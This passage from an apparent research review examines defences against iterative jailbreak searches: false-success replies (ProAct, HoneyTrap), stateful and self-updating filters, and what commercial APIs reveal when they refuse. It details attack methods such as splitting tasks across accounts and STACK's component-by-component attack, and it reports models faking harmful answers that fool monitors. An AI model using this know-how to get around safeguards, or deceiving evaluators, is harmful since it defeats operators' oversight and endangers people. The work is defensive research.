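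How well this works depends on whether the attacker's requests have something in common. Sun and colleagues prove that when the parts of a split task look like ordinary requests and the operator can't link the accounts, the operator can't tell from the requests whether one person is collecting all the answers. If honest users tend to keep recognisable accounts, the operator can still be suspicious of new ones, but they show that this advantage disappears when the attacker can retry and learn from what passes. They tested ten defences that were allowed to block at most 1% of honest requests resembling the attacker's and 0.5% of unrelated ones. Every defence either failed to stop the attacks or exceeded those limits.

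A search that keeps rewording one request is easier to detect because its queries resemble each other. But the remedies that Sun and colleagues recommend would help against both kinds of attack. They include more reliable ways to link accounts to a person and a cost for each new identity. The identity checks that Clymer and colleagues describe are also meant to impose such a cost.

### Honest users who get blocked

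A defence that judges queries in groups refuses some people because of what others have asked. Even without any attack on the defence itself, the stateful defence of Sabolić and colleagues blocked 3.5% of honest queries, ten times the 0.35% that the ordinary classifier blocked alone. The researchers had not tried to refine the instructions of the model that judges groups, so a developer could probably lower this rate. They also used public collections of chats, which may not resemble the traffic of a real service.

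Some operators already accept many mistaken blocks in return for safety. Anthropic says in a 2026 post on Claude Fable 5 that its cybersecurity classifiers have a "safety margin", meaning that they block harmless requests that don't look clearly safe. The company made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for its earlier models. It also monitors traffic offline, after the replies have gone out. This can lead to a ban without interrupting honest users, but the attacker still gets the one-bit signal until somebody acts.

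A group block is also hard to explain usefully. In the school kitchen, another cook who asks for plain carrot cake may be refused because the request falls in the blocked group. Nothing is wrong with the request, so a message naming an ingredient would be false, and rewording the request slightly probably wouldn't help. The assistant could honestly say that it has blocked a group of similar requests. But it would have to give the same message to the person who caused the block, who would then know that the operator had noticed the search.

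## Defences that send the search a false signal

A stateful defence makes refusals uninformative by refusing everything in a blocked group, but an operator can also make the feedback false. *Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes ProAct, which replaces refusals with harmless text made to look like a successful jailbreak. If the attacker's judge accepts the text, the search stops and the attacker has nothing useful.

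ProAct is designed to produce harmless replies that the attacker's judge accepts. Zhao and colleagues write S_j = 1 when the judge accepts a reply and S_g = 1 when the reply is truly harmful, so the goal is a reply for which S_j × (1 − S_g) = 1.

### How ProAct writes a false success

ProAct has three components, each a language model with its own instructions. A monitor reads every reply from the protected model. If the model answered, the user gets the answer unchanged. If it refused, the monitor summarises the topic in at most five words and passes the summary to the second component, the defender.

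The defender model writes a reply that looks like a successful jailbreak. It receives only a summary of the request, because a model that read the full request might accidentally produce something harmful. Many of its replies promise detailed instructions but give only a string of emojis or encoded characters that contains no real instructions.

The third component, the surrogate evaluator, stands in for the attacker's judge, which the defender can't see. If the evaluator rejects a false success, it returns its reasons and the defender tries again. ProAct therefore runs its own iterative search. In one test, about 91% of the false successes passed the evaluator, after an average of about two attempts.

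Under its instructions, the evaluator should accept only replies with specific, harmful content. A perfect evaluator would reject every harmless fake, so the method works only because evaluators make mistakes. A reply may also pass because it has actually become harmful.

### What happened to four attacks

Zhao and colleagues tested ProAct on six models from 2024 and 2025, using four sets of harmful tasks. The attacks were PAIR, TAP (which grows a tree of attempts and drops the unpromising branches), DAGR (an earlier attack by some of the same researchers) and X-Teaming (which spreads a request over a conversation). The success rates in this table are averages over all models and task sets.

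| Attack | Success without ProAct | Success with ProAct | Successful defences due to early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 34.4% | 0.6% | 78% |
| TAP | 41.6% | 4.0% | 86% |
| DAGR | 78.2% | 20.9% | 44% |
| X-Teaming | 85.0% | 42.2% | 87% |

The last column comes from one task set, AIR-Bench, and a slightly different group of models. It gives the share of successful defences in which the attacker's judge accepted a false success and ended the search. Zhao and colleagues put the overall average at 69%, but the 24 figures in their table average 74%. They credit the remaining defences to the models' other protections.

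Some of ProAct's results are weaker than its averages. On AIR-Bench, X-Teaming's success rate fell only from 97% to 78% against Qwen-7B and from 95% to 80% against Qwen-32B. ProAct acts only after a refusal, so it can't help when a conversation leads a model to comply without refusing. That probably explains much of its weak results against X-Teaming.

Zhao and colleagues also added ProAct to other defences on GPT-4.1-mini. This experiment comes closer to measuring the effect of the reply itself, because the checks stay the same and ProAct changes what the attacker receives after a refusal. The table averages DAGR and X-Teaming over the four task sets.

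| Protection besides the model's training | Success with ordinary refusals | Success with ProAct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.3% | 32.5% |
| Reminder to respond responsibly | 56.5% | 22.1% |
| Filter on requests | 60.6% | 25.0% |
| Filter on answers | 30.4% | 18.8% |

False successes helped in every row of the table. But an output filter that gave ordinary refusals did about as well as ProAct alone, without deceiving anyone. The filter added about 1,700 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens to a harmless request, compared with 374 and 3 for ProAct.

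ProAct was less effective in a larger test covering all 3,817 AIR-Bench tasks. X-Teaming succeeded against OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b 88.7% of the time, 86.6% with a request filter that refused normally, and 29.7% with ProAct added. The rate with ProAct had been 11% on the 100 tasks in the main experiment, so that sample probably made ProAct look better than it is.

Zhao and colleagues say they took success rates from the attack programs' own reports, which would normally count a false success as a real one. They must have removed the false successes, but they don't explain how.

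### Do refusals teach the attacker?

Zhao and colleagues argue that ordinary refusals help attackers improve their attempts. As evidence, they ran PAIR against a request filter and recorded when the attack succeeded.

| Step | Cumulative success | New successes | Success rate among attacks still running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 12 | 12% |
| 2 | 26% | 14 | 16% |
| 3 | 36% | 10 | 14% |
| 4 | 80% | 44 | 69% |
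| 5 | 100% | 20 | 100% |

The sample of 100 contains only attacks that eventually succeeded, so the final total had to be 100%. The filter's 88% rejection rate at the first step also applies only to these attacks, and its rate for all attacks could well be higher.

New successes rose from 10 to 44 at step four, which suggests that the later attempts were better. If every attempt had the same chance of success, each step would bring fewer new successes than the one before, because fewer attacks would still be running. Differences in difficulty between goals would make the decline steeper, since attacks would succeed on the easy goals first.

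The attempts may have improved for reasons other than the wording of the refusals. PAIR's attacker also sees its own failed attempts, and Zhao and colleagues had no comparison group that worked without feedback. The success rate barely changed over the first three steps, so any learning from refusals took a while to show. Zhao and colleagues describe the filter as a verifier for the attacker, by which they claim only that the attacker learns that an attempt failed, not why.

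ProAct's success doesn't settle the question either, because stopping a search early also prevents lucky successes. Suppose each attempt has a chance p of drawing a real harmful answer and a chance q of drawing a false one that the judge accepts. The search ends at whichever comes first, so the chance that it ends with a real answer is at most

p / (p + q)

Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding, and the defence answers half of the failed attempts with a false success. A search that stops at the first apparent success then has about a 2% chance of ending with a real one. Without false successes, the same search would have about a 60% chance of succeeding within 90 attempts. This calculation assumes that the attacker doesn't use replies to improve later attempts. ProAct, which returns false successes, could therefore stop even a Best-of-N search, which tries random variations of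 a prompt until one appears to work.

### Attackers who check the answer

The calculation assumes that the attacker stops at the first apparent success. But somebody who wants the harmful information will presumably read the answer, notice that it is useless and start the search again. Once the attacker recognises a false success, it provides the same one bit of information as a fixed refusal. The four attacks in the main tests used their original settings and were not adapted to ProAct.

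Automated checking is harder. In another test, Zhao and colleagues gave 100 false successes to a judge that scores compliance from 1 to 5. The average score was 4.80 with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and 4.52 with GPT-5. The GPT-5 result matters because GPT-4.1-mini ran both the attackers' judges and ProAct's surrogate evaluator in the other tests, so the two sides may have shared blind spots. But neither judge was warned that the answers might be fake.

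Judges seem to spot fake harmful answers much better when warned about them. *Training with Honeypots* (Simko, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) compared real harmful answers with fakes that sound harmful but are no use in practice. Ordinary judges flagged 93.3% of the real answers and 90.6% of the fakes. A stronger judge, explicitly told to reject fakes, accepted 78.2% of the real answers and 36.1% of the fakes. People rated the real answers 3.38 out of 4 for practical usefulness and the fakes 1.50.

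If one attempt in 100 got a real answer and all the others got fakes like these, the stronger judge would still accept about 46 fakes for every real answer, and the ordinary judges would accept about 96. A determined attacker could read 46 short texts in an afternoon. But if only one attempt in 1,000 got a real answer, the stronger judge would accept about 460 fakes for every real answer. False successes therefore create the most work for the attacker when the underlying safeguards are already strict.

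Some defences try to use up more of the attacker's resources by keeping the attacker busy. *HoneyTrap* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses four cooperating AI agents to delay replies, give vague or misleading answers, analyse the attack and coordinate the response. Unlike ProAct, which is meant to satisfy the attacker so that they stop, HoneyTrap is meant to prolong the conversation without letting them make progress.

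On 100 attack dialogues, HoneyTrap limited attack success to 5.7–14.0% across four models, compared with 11.4–26.4% for the best alternative on each model. Each exchange took 1.2 to 1.5 seconds, a delay that Li and colleagues regard as part of the defence. It is hard to tell how much of the attacker's effort HoneyTrap wastes, because Li and colleagues report both a 39–62% advantage over other defences on one model and a 19.8-fold increase over "baseline scenarios".

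### What an honest user receives

When a model wrongly refuses an honest request, ProAct gives the user a fabricated answer. Suppose a nurse asks what dose of a painkiller would be dangerous for a child, and the model mistakes the question for a threat. After an ordinary refusal, the nurse would lose a few seconds and look the dose up elsewhere, but a fabricated answer might contain a made-up number.

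The more convincing a false success is, the more likely an honest user is to believe it. A string of emojis, for example, would probably mislead nobody in a hospital. When Zhao and colleagues used larger models as the defender, attack success fell from 35% to 19%, which they attribute to more realistic replies. But realistic replies could also make mistakes more dangerous for people who weren't attacking the model.

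Zhao and colleagues report that ProAct has no effect on usefulness. GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen-32B got exactly the same scores with and without it on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions about things like length and formatting. This shows that the monitor rarely mistakes an ordinary answer for a refusal. But IFEval contains few requests that a model would refuse, so it doesn't measure what happens to honest users whom the model refuses. A better test would use harmless requests that look suspicious and count how many people received a false answer and how many believed it.

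Li and colleagues' evidence has the same gap. They found that answers remained helpful in 100 harmless dialogues, but these covered subjects such as writing, mathematics and coding, so they don't show what HoneyTrap does to an honest user it mistakes for an attacker.

Even rare mistakes would affect many people. Sabolić and colleagues measured a 0.35% rate of mistaken blocks for an ordinary classifier. At that rate, a service that receives a million honest queries a day would send fabricated answers to 3,500 of them.

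Some developers have rules that seem to exclude this. Anthropic published a new "constitution" for its Claude models in January 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles*). According to a passage that the blogger thezvi quotes in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Claude may withhold its reasons for declining, but "it should be transparent about the fact that it isn't helping". That permits a fixed refusal but rules out a false success, at least when Claude writes it. A separate program like ProAct might technically fall outside the rule, but it would still deceive users.

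Deception can also mislead the people who test safeguards. In *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025), Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues found that some models already fake harmful answers without being told to. The fakes fooled every output-only monitor they tested, which makes benchmark scores unreliable. More capable models were better at faking. Simple detectors that read a model's internal activity could still identify the fakes, but outside testers usually have no access to that activity. A tester whose search stopped at a false success could also miss a real weakness that a more patient attacker would find.

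Simko and colleagues use fake answers in a way that should deceive fewer honest users. They train a model to prefer a useless answer to a usable harmful one when an attack gets past its refusals, but to treat both as bad outcomes, so the fake answers don't replace refusals. In their attacks on Qwen-3 8B, the training reduced human ratings of the answers' practical usefulness from 2.43 to 1.71 out of 4 with one underlying defence, and from 1.95 to 0.84 with another. Average attack success also fell in seven of eight settings.

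### A defence that changes during the search

An operator can also disrupt a search without falsely signalling success. Kaneko, Talat and Baldwin (2025), in *Online Learning Defense against Iterative Jailbreak Attacks via Prompt Optimization*, built a defence that updates itself during an attack, so what the attacker learned from an earlier refusal may no longer be true. The theoretical results on evading filters assume a fixed filter, and this defence breaks that assumption.

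Kaneko and colleagues use a small language model to rewrite each request before it reaches the protected model. They first train the small model to recover the plain harmful request from its jailbreak version. They then reward it for rewrites that lead the protected model to answer harmless requests well and refuse harmful ones.

The rewriter keeps learning while in use. Whenever the protected model's reply contains one of 208 refusal phrases, the system treats the request as harmful and trains the rewriter to make the model more likely to refuse similar requests. The system updates the rewriter after every five inputs, and also retrains it on old harmful and harmless examples so that it doesn't lose what it learned from them.

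An iterative search sends many similar requests, which could push the rewriter too far in one direction. To prevent this, the system keeps a running average of past updates and splits each new update g into a part that follows the average direction, g∥, and a part at right angles to it, g⊥. It then applies

g′ = 0.01 × g∥ + g⊥

The repeated part of the update shrinks to a hundredth of its size, while anything new keeps its full effect. Without this step, attack success on Llama 3 was 10.9 percentage points higher.

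The table gives the results for PAIR, with the safety classifier Llama Guard deciding which answers were harmful.

| Protected model | No defence | Rewriter without updates | Rewriter with updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | 69% | 43% | 30% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 88% | 58% | 32% |
| Llama 3 70B | 98% | 61% | 31% |

Updating the rewriter reduced the success rates of all five attacks in the study by 13 to 30 percentage points compared with leaving it unchanged. The attacks still succeeded 23% to 38% of the time, so the defence is much more reliable at slowing a search than at stopping it.

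Some of the gain probably doesn't come from disrupting feedback. Updating also helped against two attacks that don't iterate, presumably because the rewriter had more recent attacks to learn from. Researchers could separate the two effects by training the rewriter on the same new examples but holding it fixed during each search.

Updating the rewriter added only a few milliseconds to the average reply on a machine with eight powerful graphics processors, but that figure excludes the time spent on rewriting. Kaneko and colleagues warn that the extra computation could still be a problem for real-time services or those with limited hardware. On harmless requests, they measured perplexity, which is lower when the model better predicts a good reference answer. With the updated rewriter, perplexity improved from 6.8 to 5.9 on gpt-4o-mini, from 7.2 to 6.3 on OLMo 2 and from 7.4 to 7.0 on Llama 3.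 The rewriter without updates did slightly better, by 0.2 on each model.

Wrong refusals could still build up and harm honest users. The system treats every refusal as evidence of a harmful request, so one wrong refusal trains it to refuse similar requests in future. Training on harmless examples should limit this, but perhaps not for unusual subjects that those examples don't cover. Users who are refused at least know that they have been, and the operator can still explain why.

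## What deployed systems reveal when they refuse

Commercial AI services generally disclose when they refuse a request, and many also give a reason. Chatbot users see this as a message on the screen. An automated search would more likely use an API, the interface through which programs send requests to a model. An API refusal can include labels, error codes and token counts that a program can read without interpreting any English.

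### Labels, error codes and delays

Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for developers, describes what happens when a safety classifier blocks a request to one of the newer Claude models. The developer gets a normal response with a field that labels it a refusal. Another field gives the policy area, which can be cyber harm, biological harm, the development of competing AI models, attempts to extract the model's reasoning, or a general category for other harms. The response also includes a sentence such as "This request was declined because it could enable cyber harm." If the refusal doesn't fit any of these areas, both the area and the sentence are empty.

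Anthropic used to return only the refusal label and left developers to write their own message for users. Even that label would help a search, because phrase lists and judges sometimes misclassify refusals as answers. A program can read the label to detect a classifier's block without this error, but it still needs a judge for refusals that the model writes itself.

These fields are easy to read. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) publishes testing software that automatically records the policy area and the explanation, and can list several areas if a request triggered more than one.

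OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes an API error code, "cyber_policy", that can mean two different things. For most customers, OpenAI monitors traffic over time and may suspend access when suspicious activity passes a threshold. Every request during the suspension gets the error, so the error gives no information about any particular request. For customers whose data OpenAI has agreed not to keep, it also blocks individual requests, presumably because it can't review their traffic later. An attacker with that kind of account would get more useful feedback, since an error can refer to one particular request.

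Response times can also give attackers information. OpenAI sometimes holds back an answer from GPT-5 while it runs extra checks on a user who may be breaking its rules. The answer starts late if the request passes, and the user gets no text if it fails. A late answer could therefore show an attacker that an allowed request had looked suspicious, which one-bit feedback would not. The signal is unreliable, because the delay may reflect the user's history and answers can be slow for many other reasons. OpenAI discloses the extra checks, and its *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* mentions a notice that users may see during one.

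Microsoft and Amazon also sell access to other companies' models. When Azure OpenAI blocks a request or an answer, Microsoft returns an error that names the category, such as violence or self-harm. When Claude Fable 5 refuses on Amazon Bedrock, Amazon passes on the policy area and an explanation.

The table describes the companies' documentation as of December 2026, except for the Amazon entry, which describes a feature from June 2026.

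| Service | What a blocked request returns | Other signals |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic API | Refusal label, policy area, short explanation | Where the answer stopped, token counts, which model answered |
| OpenAI API, cybersecurity checks | Error code for cybersecurity policy | Suspended access; for some customers, errors partway through an answer |
| OpenAI API, GPT-5 checks | No text, or an error once OpenAI has blocked the user | Delay during extra checks |
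| Azure OpenAI | Error naming the category | Separate checks on requests and answers |
| Claude Fable 5 on Amazon Bedrock | Refusal label, policy area, short explanation | A credit towards retrying on another model |

People who use an app built on one of these services may see much less, because the app's developer receives the labels and can replace them all with a single stock message.

### What a category is worth to an attacker

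Anthropic's label has six possible values, five policy areas and none, so it can carry at most log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits, and only if all six are equally likely. An attacker who asks for malware already expects the label to be "cyber", and so learns almost nothing from it beyond the fact that the request failed.

An unexpected category would be more informative. An attacker with a biology goal who gets a refusal for cyber harm learns that something other than the goal triggered the block. Even then, the category doesn't identify the passage responsible, which may be text the user never typed. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the checks cover everything the model reads, including files, web search results and its memory of earlier conversations.

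This frustrates honest users, who may not know what to fix. Anthropic tells them that editing the previous message before retrying often helps. In an example OpenAI published, GPT-5.5 returns the message "This chat was flagged for possible cybersecurity risk" with a suggestion to rephrase the request if the flag seems wrong. OpenAI adds on its help page that new wording doesn't change whether a request is allowed.

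A suggestion to rephrase doesn't help an automated search, which already rephrases its prompts. It could matter more for an AI agent that reads the refusal and treats it as encouragement to keep trying, as happened with the recovery advice that Lian and colleagues tested.

Anthropic also charges for some refusals. Customers normally pay nothing when a classifier blocks a request before any output, except when the block concerns biology, competing AI models or extracting the model's reasoning. Anthropic says it charges for these to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards, and only in areas where it measures few mistaken blocks. Cybersecurity refusals are still free. The charge probably deters attackers much less than bans do, since even a very long search costs little in query fees.

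### Claude Fable 5 and the refusals users couldn't see

Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported the launch of Claude Fable 5 on June 9. Anthropic had previously given only selected organisations access to a model this capable. In its launch post, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, the company explains that a weaker model, Opus 4.8, answers instead of Fable 5 when a classifier detects a request about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation. Anthropic promised to tell users whenever this happened.

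Anthropic planned different safeguards for requests that could help people build advanced AI models. In the system card, which describes the model's safety testing, Anthropic wrote that these safeguards would "not be visible to the user" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would make the answer less effective by changing the prompt or adjusting the model's internal workings. It expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

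AI researchers objected, and Anthropic changed course the day after the launch. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, reports that the company promised to send these requests visibly to Opus 4.8 and have the API return a reason. The article describes the original safeguard as a silent switch to a less capable model, but according to the system card, the safeguard interfered with Fable 5 itself and did not switch models.

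Anthropic hid the safeguard because people can get feedback by probing a visible one. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes the company as saying "Visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust". Hidden safeguards could target fewer requests, which let Anthropic release the model quickly with very few mistaken interventions. In the same statement, Anthropic called this the wrong trade-off.

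This kind of hidden safeguard works a little like ProAct, because the attacker gets a poor answer and no sign of a refusal. It also has the same drawback for honest users. A researcher whose code ran badly could not have known whether Fable 5 had made an ordinary mistake or Anthropic had weakened the model's help.

Anthropic's argument for secrecy looks weaker in hindsight. By September 2026, Anthropic reported few mistaken blocks for several safeguards, including the now visible one for AI development. Making that safeguard visible evidently didn't force the company to block large numbers of honest requests in this area, though this doesn't show how well the safeguard resists probing.

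The routing now depends on the subject of the request. On the Fable models, including Fable 5.2, Anthropic sends flagged requests about biology or AI development to Opus 5 and those about offensive cybersecurity to Opus 4.8. No other model answers attempts to extract the model's reasoning. In Claude's apps, users see a notice about the switch and a label on the answer. If they turn switching off, a block pauses the conversation instead. Developers who use the API have to set up switching themselves.

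When a classifier blocks a request to Fable, a weaker model answers instead. The response names that model and, normally, the policy area behind the switch, so an attacker can still tell that the request was blocked. The weaker model's answer also complicates a search, because a judge that doesn't check which model answered might count it as a success against Fable.

One feature does reduce the feedback, although Anthropic built it to save customers money. After an API conversation switches models, later turns usually go straight to the substitute for about an hour. The original model's classifiers don't check those turns, so the attacker learns nothing about those classifiers. But Anthropic identifies the conversation by its earlier messages, so the feature would barely affect a search that starts a new conversation for every attempt.

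### Knowing which safeguard refused

Anthropic's API also reveals which part of the system refused. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a classifier's block has the refusal label, a failed check on the input returns an error code, and a refusal by the model itself is ordinary text. An older Anthropic billing guide says that the model's own refusals also have the label, but that the policy area still identifies the classifier responsible.

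Learning which check blocked a request can help an attacker more than a stated reason. Suppose a request must pass three independent checks, and each lets through one attempt in 100. An attacker who learns only that an attempt failed will get past all three about once in a million attempts. If the attacker can see which check blocked the attempt, and can keep whatever worked on the earlier ones, each check takes about 100 attempts, or about 300 in total.

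In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) studied an attack that uses what a system reveals when it refuses. Their test system had a classifier for requests, a language model, and a classifier for answers. They set the classifiers strictly enough to refuse 15% of harmless requests, which would be far too many for most real services. The strongest ordinary attack they tried had a 0% success rate on a set of clearly harmful requests.

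STACK, short for "staged attack", attacks the components separately and then combines the results. It succeeded on 71% of the same requests when the attacker could see which component had blocked each query. A version for attackers who can't see this succeeded on 33%.

The two versions were different attacks, so the 38-point gap between them doesn't measure the value of knowing which component refused. When the blocking component was visible, the attacker searched against the target system, learning only whether each component accepted or rejected a query. In the other version, the attacker developed the attack on a substitute system whose classifiers were fully accessible, then tried the result on the target. The first search used 507 hours on H100 graphics processors, and the second used 15.

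The visible version also queried the target far more. Based on the settings McKenzie and colleagues report, its search would have needed roughly 800,000 queries, assuming each step tested one new candidate on 16 requests. The version that relied on a substitute needed only 40 attempts per request on the target, so an operator would be less likely to notice it.

Even the attack with the 33% success rate used some of this information. To save time, McKenzie and colleagues chose the most promising candidates by testing them on the target's individual components. They expect the attack would also work without this shortcut, but the success rate might be lower. A proper comparison would run the same search on the same system, with and without information about which component refused.

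The three-check example also exaggerates the benefit, because what defeats one component can interfere with what defeats another. McKenzie and colleagues found that STACK was worse than the ordinary attack at getting harmful answers from the model without classifiers around it.

The attacks relied on knowing which component had blocked a query, and attackers could learn this from commercial systems. Claude Opus 4's interface showed the component, while for GPT-5 attackers could infer it from indirect signs across successive queries. McKenzie and colleagues found weaknesses in both systems by attacking their components separately, but the 71% and 33% figures apply only to the test system.

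### Making refusals look alike

McKenzie and colleagues recommend making refusals look similar whether they come from a classifier or the model. An operator could do this by having the model write the refusal after a classifier blocks a request. They also recommend running every check even after one has blocked the request, because stopping early makes the refusal arrive sooner.

The extra checks shouldn't add much computation for legitimate requests, since a request that nothing blocks goes through all of them anyway. They would add more during an attack, when the operator would generate complete answers and then discard them.

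A fixed refusal can reveal which safeguard blocked a request. If a classifier always returns the same sentence and the model writes a new refusal each time, an attacker who sees the repeated sentence can tell that it came from the classifier. The attacker still doesn't know why the request failed, but knows which safeguard to work on. To hide this, an operator would have to use the same stock message for the model's own refusals or let the model write all of them.

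*0%, 45%, or 99%* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) shows that the total number of refusals reveals little about their source. The researchers counted how many refusals came from a guardrail and how many from the model behind it. In the study's main realistic setting, the guardrail blocked 28 to 30 of every 100 attacks and the model refused another 34 to 44, so the guardrail produced 41% to 45% of the refusals. Its share fell to 0% when the harmful content was in a part of the input that the guardrail couldn't read. It rose to 99% when the researchers showed the guardrail the plain request behind a disguised attack, information that no real operator would have.

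In another of their tests, two systems with guardrails refused 100 and 91 of 100 harmful requests, so they looked about equally safe from outside. But the first system's guardrail had produced 99 of its refusals, while the second system's had produced none.

Zhang and colleagues could tell which refusals came from the guardrail because they knew its exact stock message. They call identifying a refusal's source from outside the system a research problem in its own right, although they cite other researchers who have done it to choose an attack. Hiding the source therefore seems worthwhile, but an operator can't rely on it completely. An attacker may also train a substitute model on a guardrail's answers to approximate it.

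A refusal that cuts off an answer partway is especially hard to disguise. Many services show an answer as the model writes it, and a classifier may block the rest after the user has seen the beginning. The attacker then knows that the request got past the input check, that the model agreed to answer, and roughly where the output became unacceptable. Anthropic tells developers to discard the partial text, but an attacker has no reason to do so.

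An operator can avoid this by holding back the whole answer until every check is finished. Anthropic does something similar when a developer has chosen to receive complete answers and set up a switch to another model. The response then leaves out the blocked text, but the usage record still shows how many tokens the first model produced. A developer may need that figure to understand the bill, but an attacker could use it to tell an early block from a late one.

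Commercial services have good reasons to disclose more than McKenzie and colleagues recommend. Developers need to recognise a refusal so that their software can try another model, and the best substitute depends on the policy area that triggered the refusal. Anthropic can now choose the substitute automatically, so developers need this information less, but its API still reports the policy area.

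### What developers promise to explain

In its *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how its models should behave, OpenAI promises transparency about the important rules and the reasons for them. OpenAI says it provides this mainly by publishing the document, which is different from explaining every refusal. Attackers can read a published rule before they send a query, so a refusal that repeats it reveals only that the rule applied to this request.

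For individual replies, the October 2025 version tells models to be explicit when they can't carry out an instruction, except where privileged information is involved. OpenAI follows its transparency principles in its own consumer products, such as ChatGPT, but only encourages developers who use its API to do the same. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record an August 18, 2026 update that added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

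Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should be open about not helping. The hidden safeguard in Fable 5 fitted badly with that rule, even though Anthropic was weakening the answers from outside and Claude wasn't choosing to withhold help. The constitution lets Claude keep its reasons to itself, but after the backlash Anthropic went further and told developers, in the statement Willison quotes, "You should have visibility into the safeguards we have in place, and why."

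Both companies are much more protective of their models' reasoning. OpenAI shows at most a summary, partly because the full reasoning may contain material that breaks the rules and partly for competitive reasons. Anthropic blocks requests to extract its models' reasoning. This fits Kaneko and Baldwin's finding that attacks needed fewer queries when the reasoning was visible.

None of this documentation gives the number of attempts a search needs under different refusal messages. When Anthropic moved from a bare refusal label to a policy area and an explanation, it was also releasing new models and changing its classifiers, so comparing attack lengths before and after the move couldn't isolate the effect of the message. An operator could isolate it by randomly giving some test accounts the old response and others the new one.
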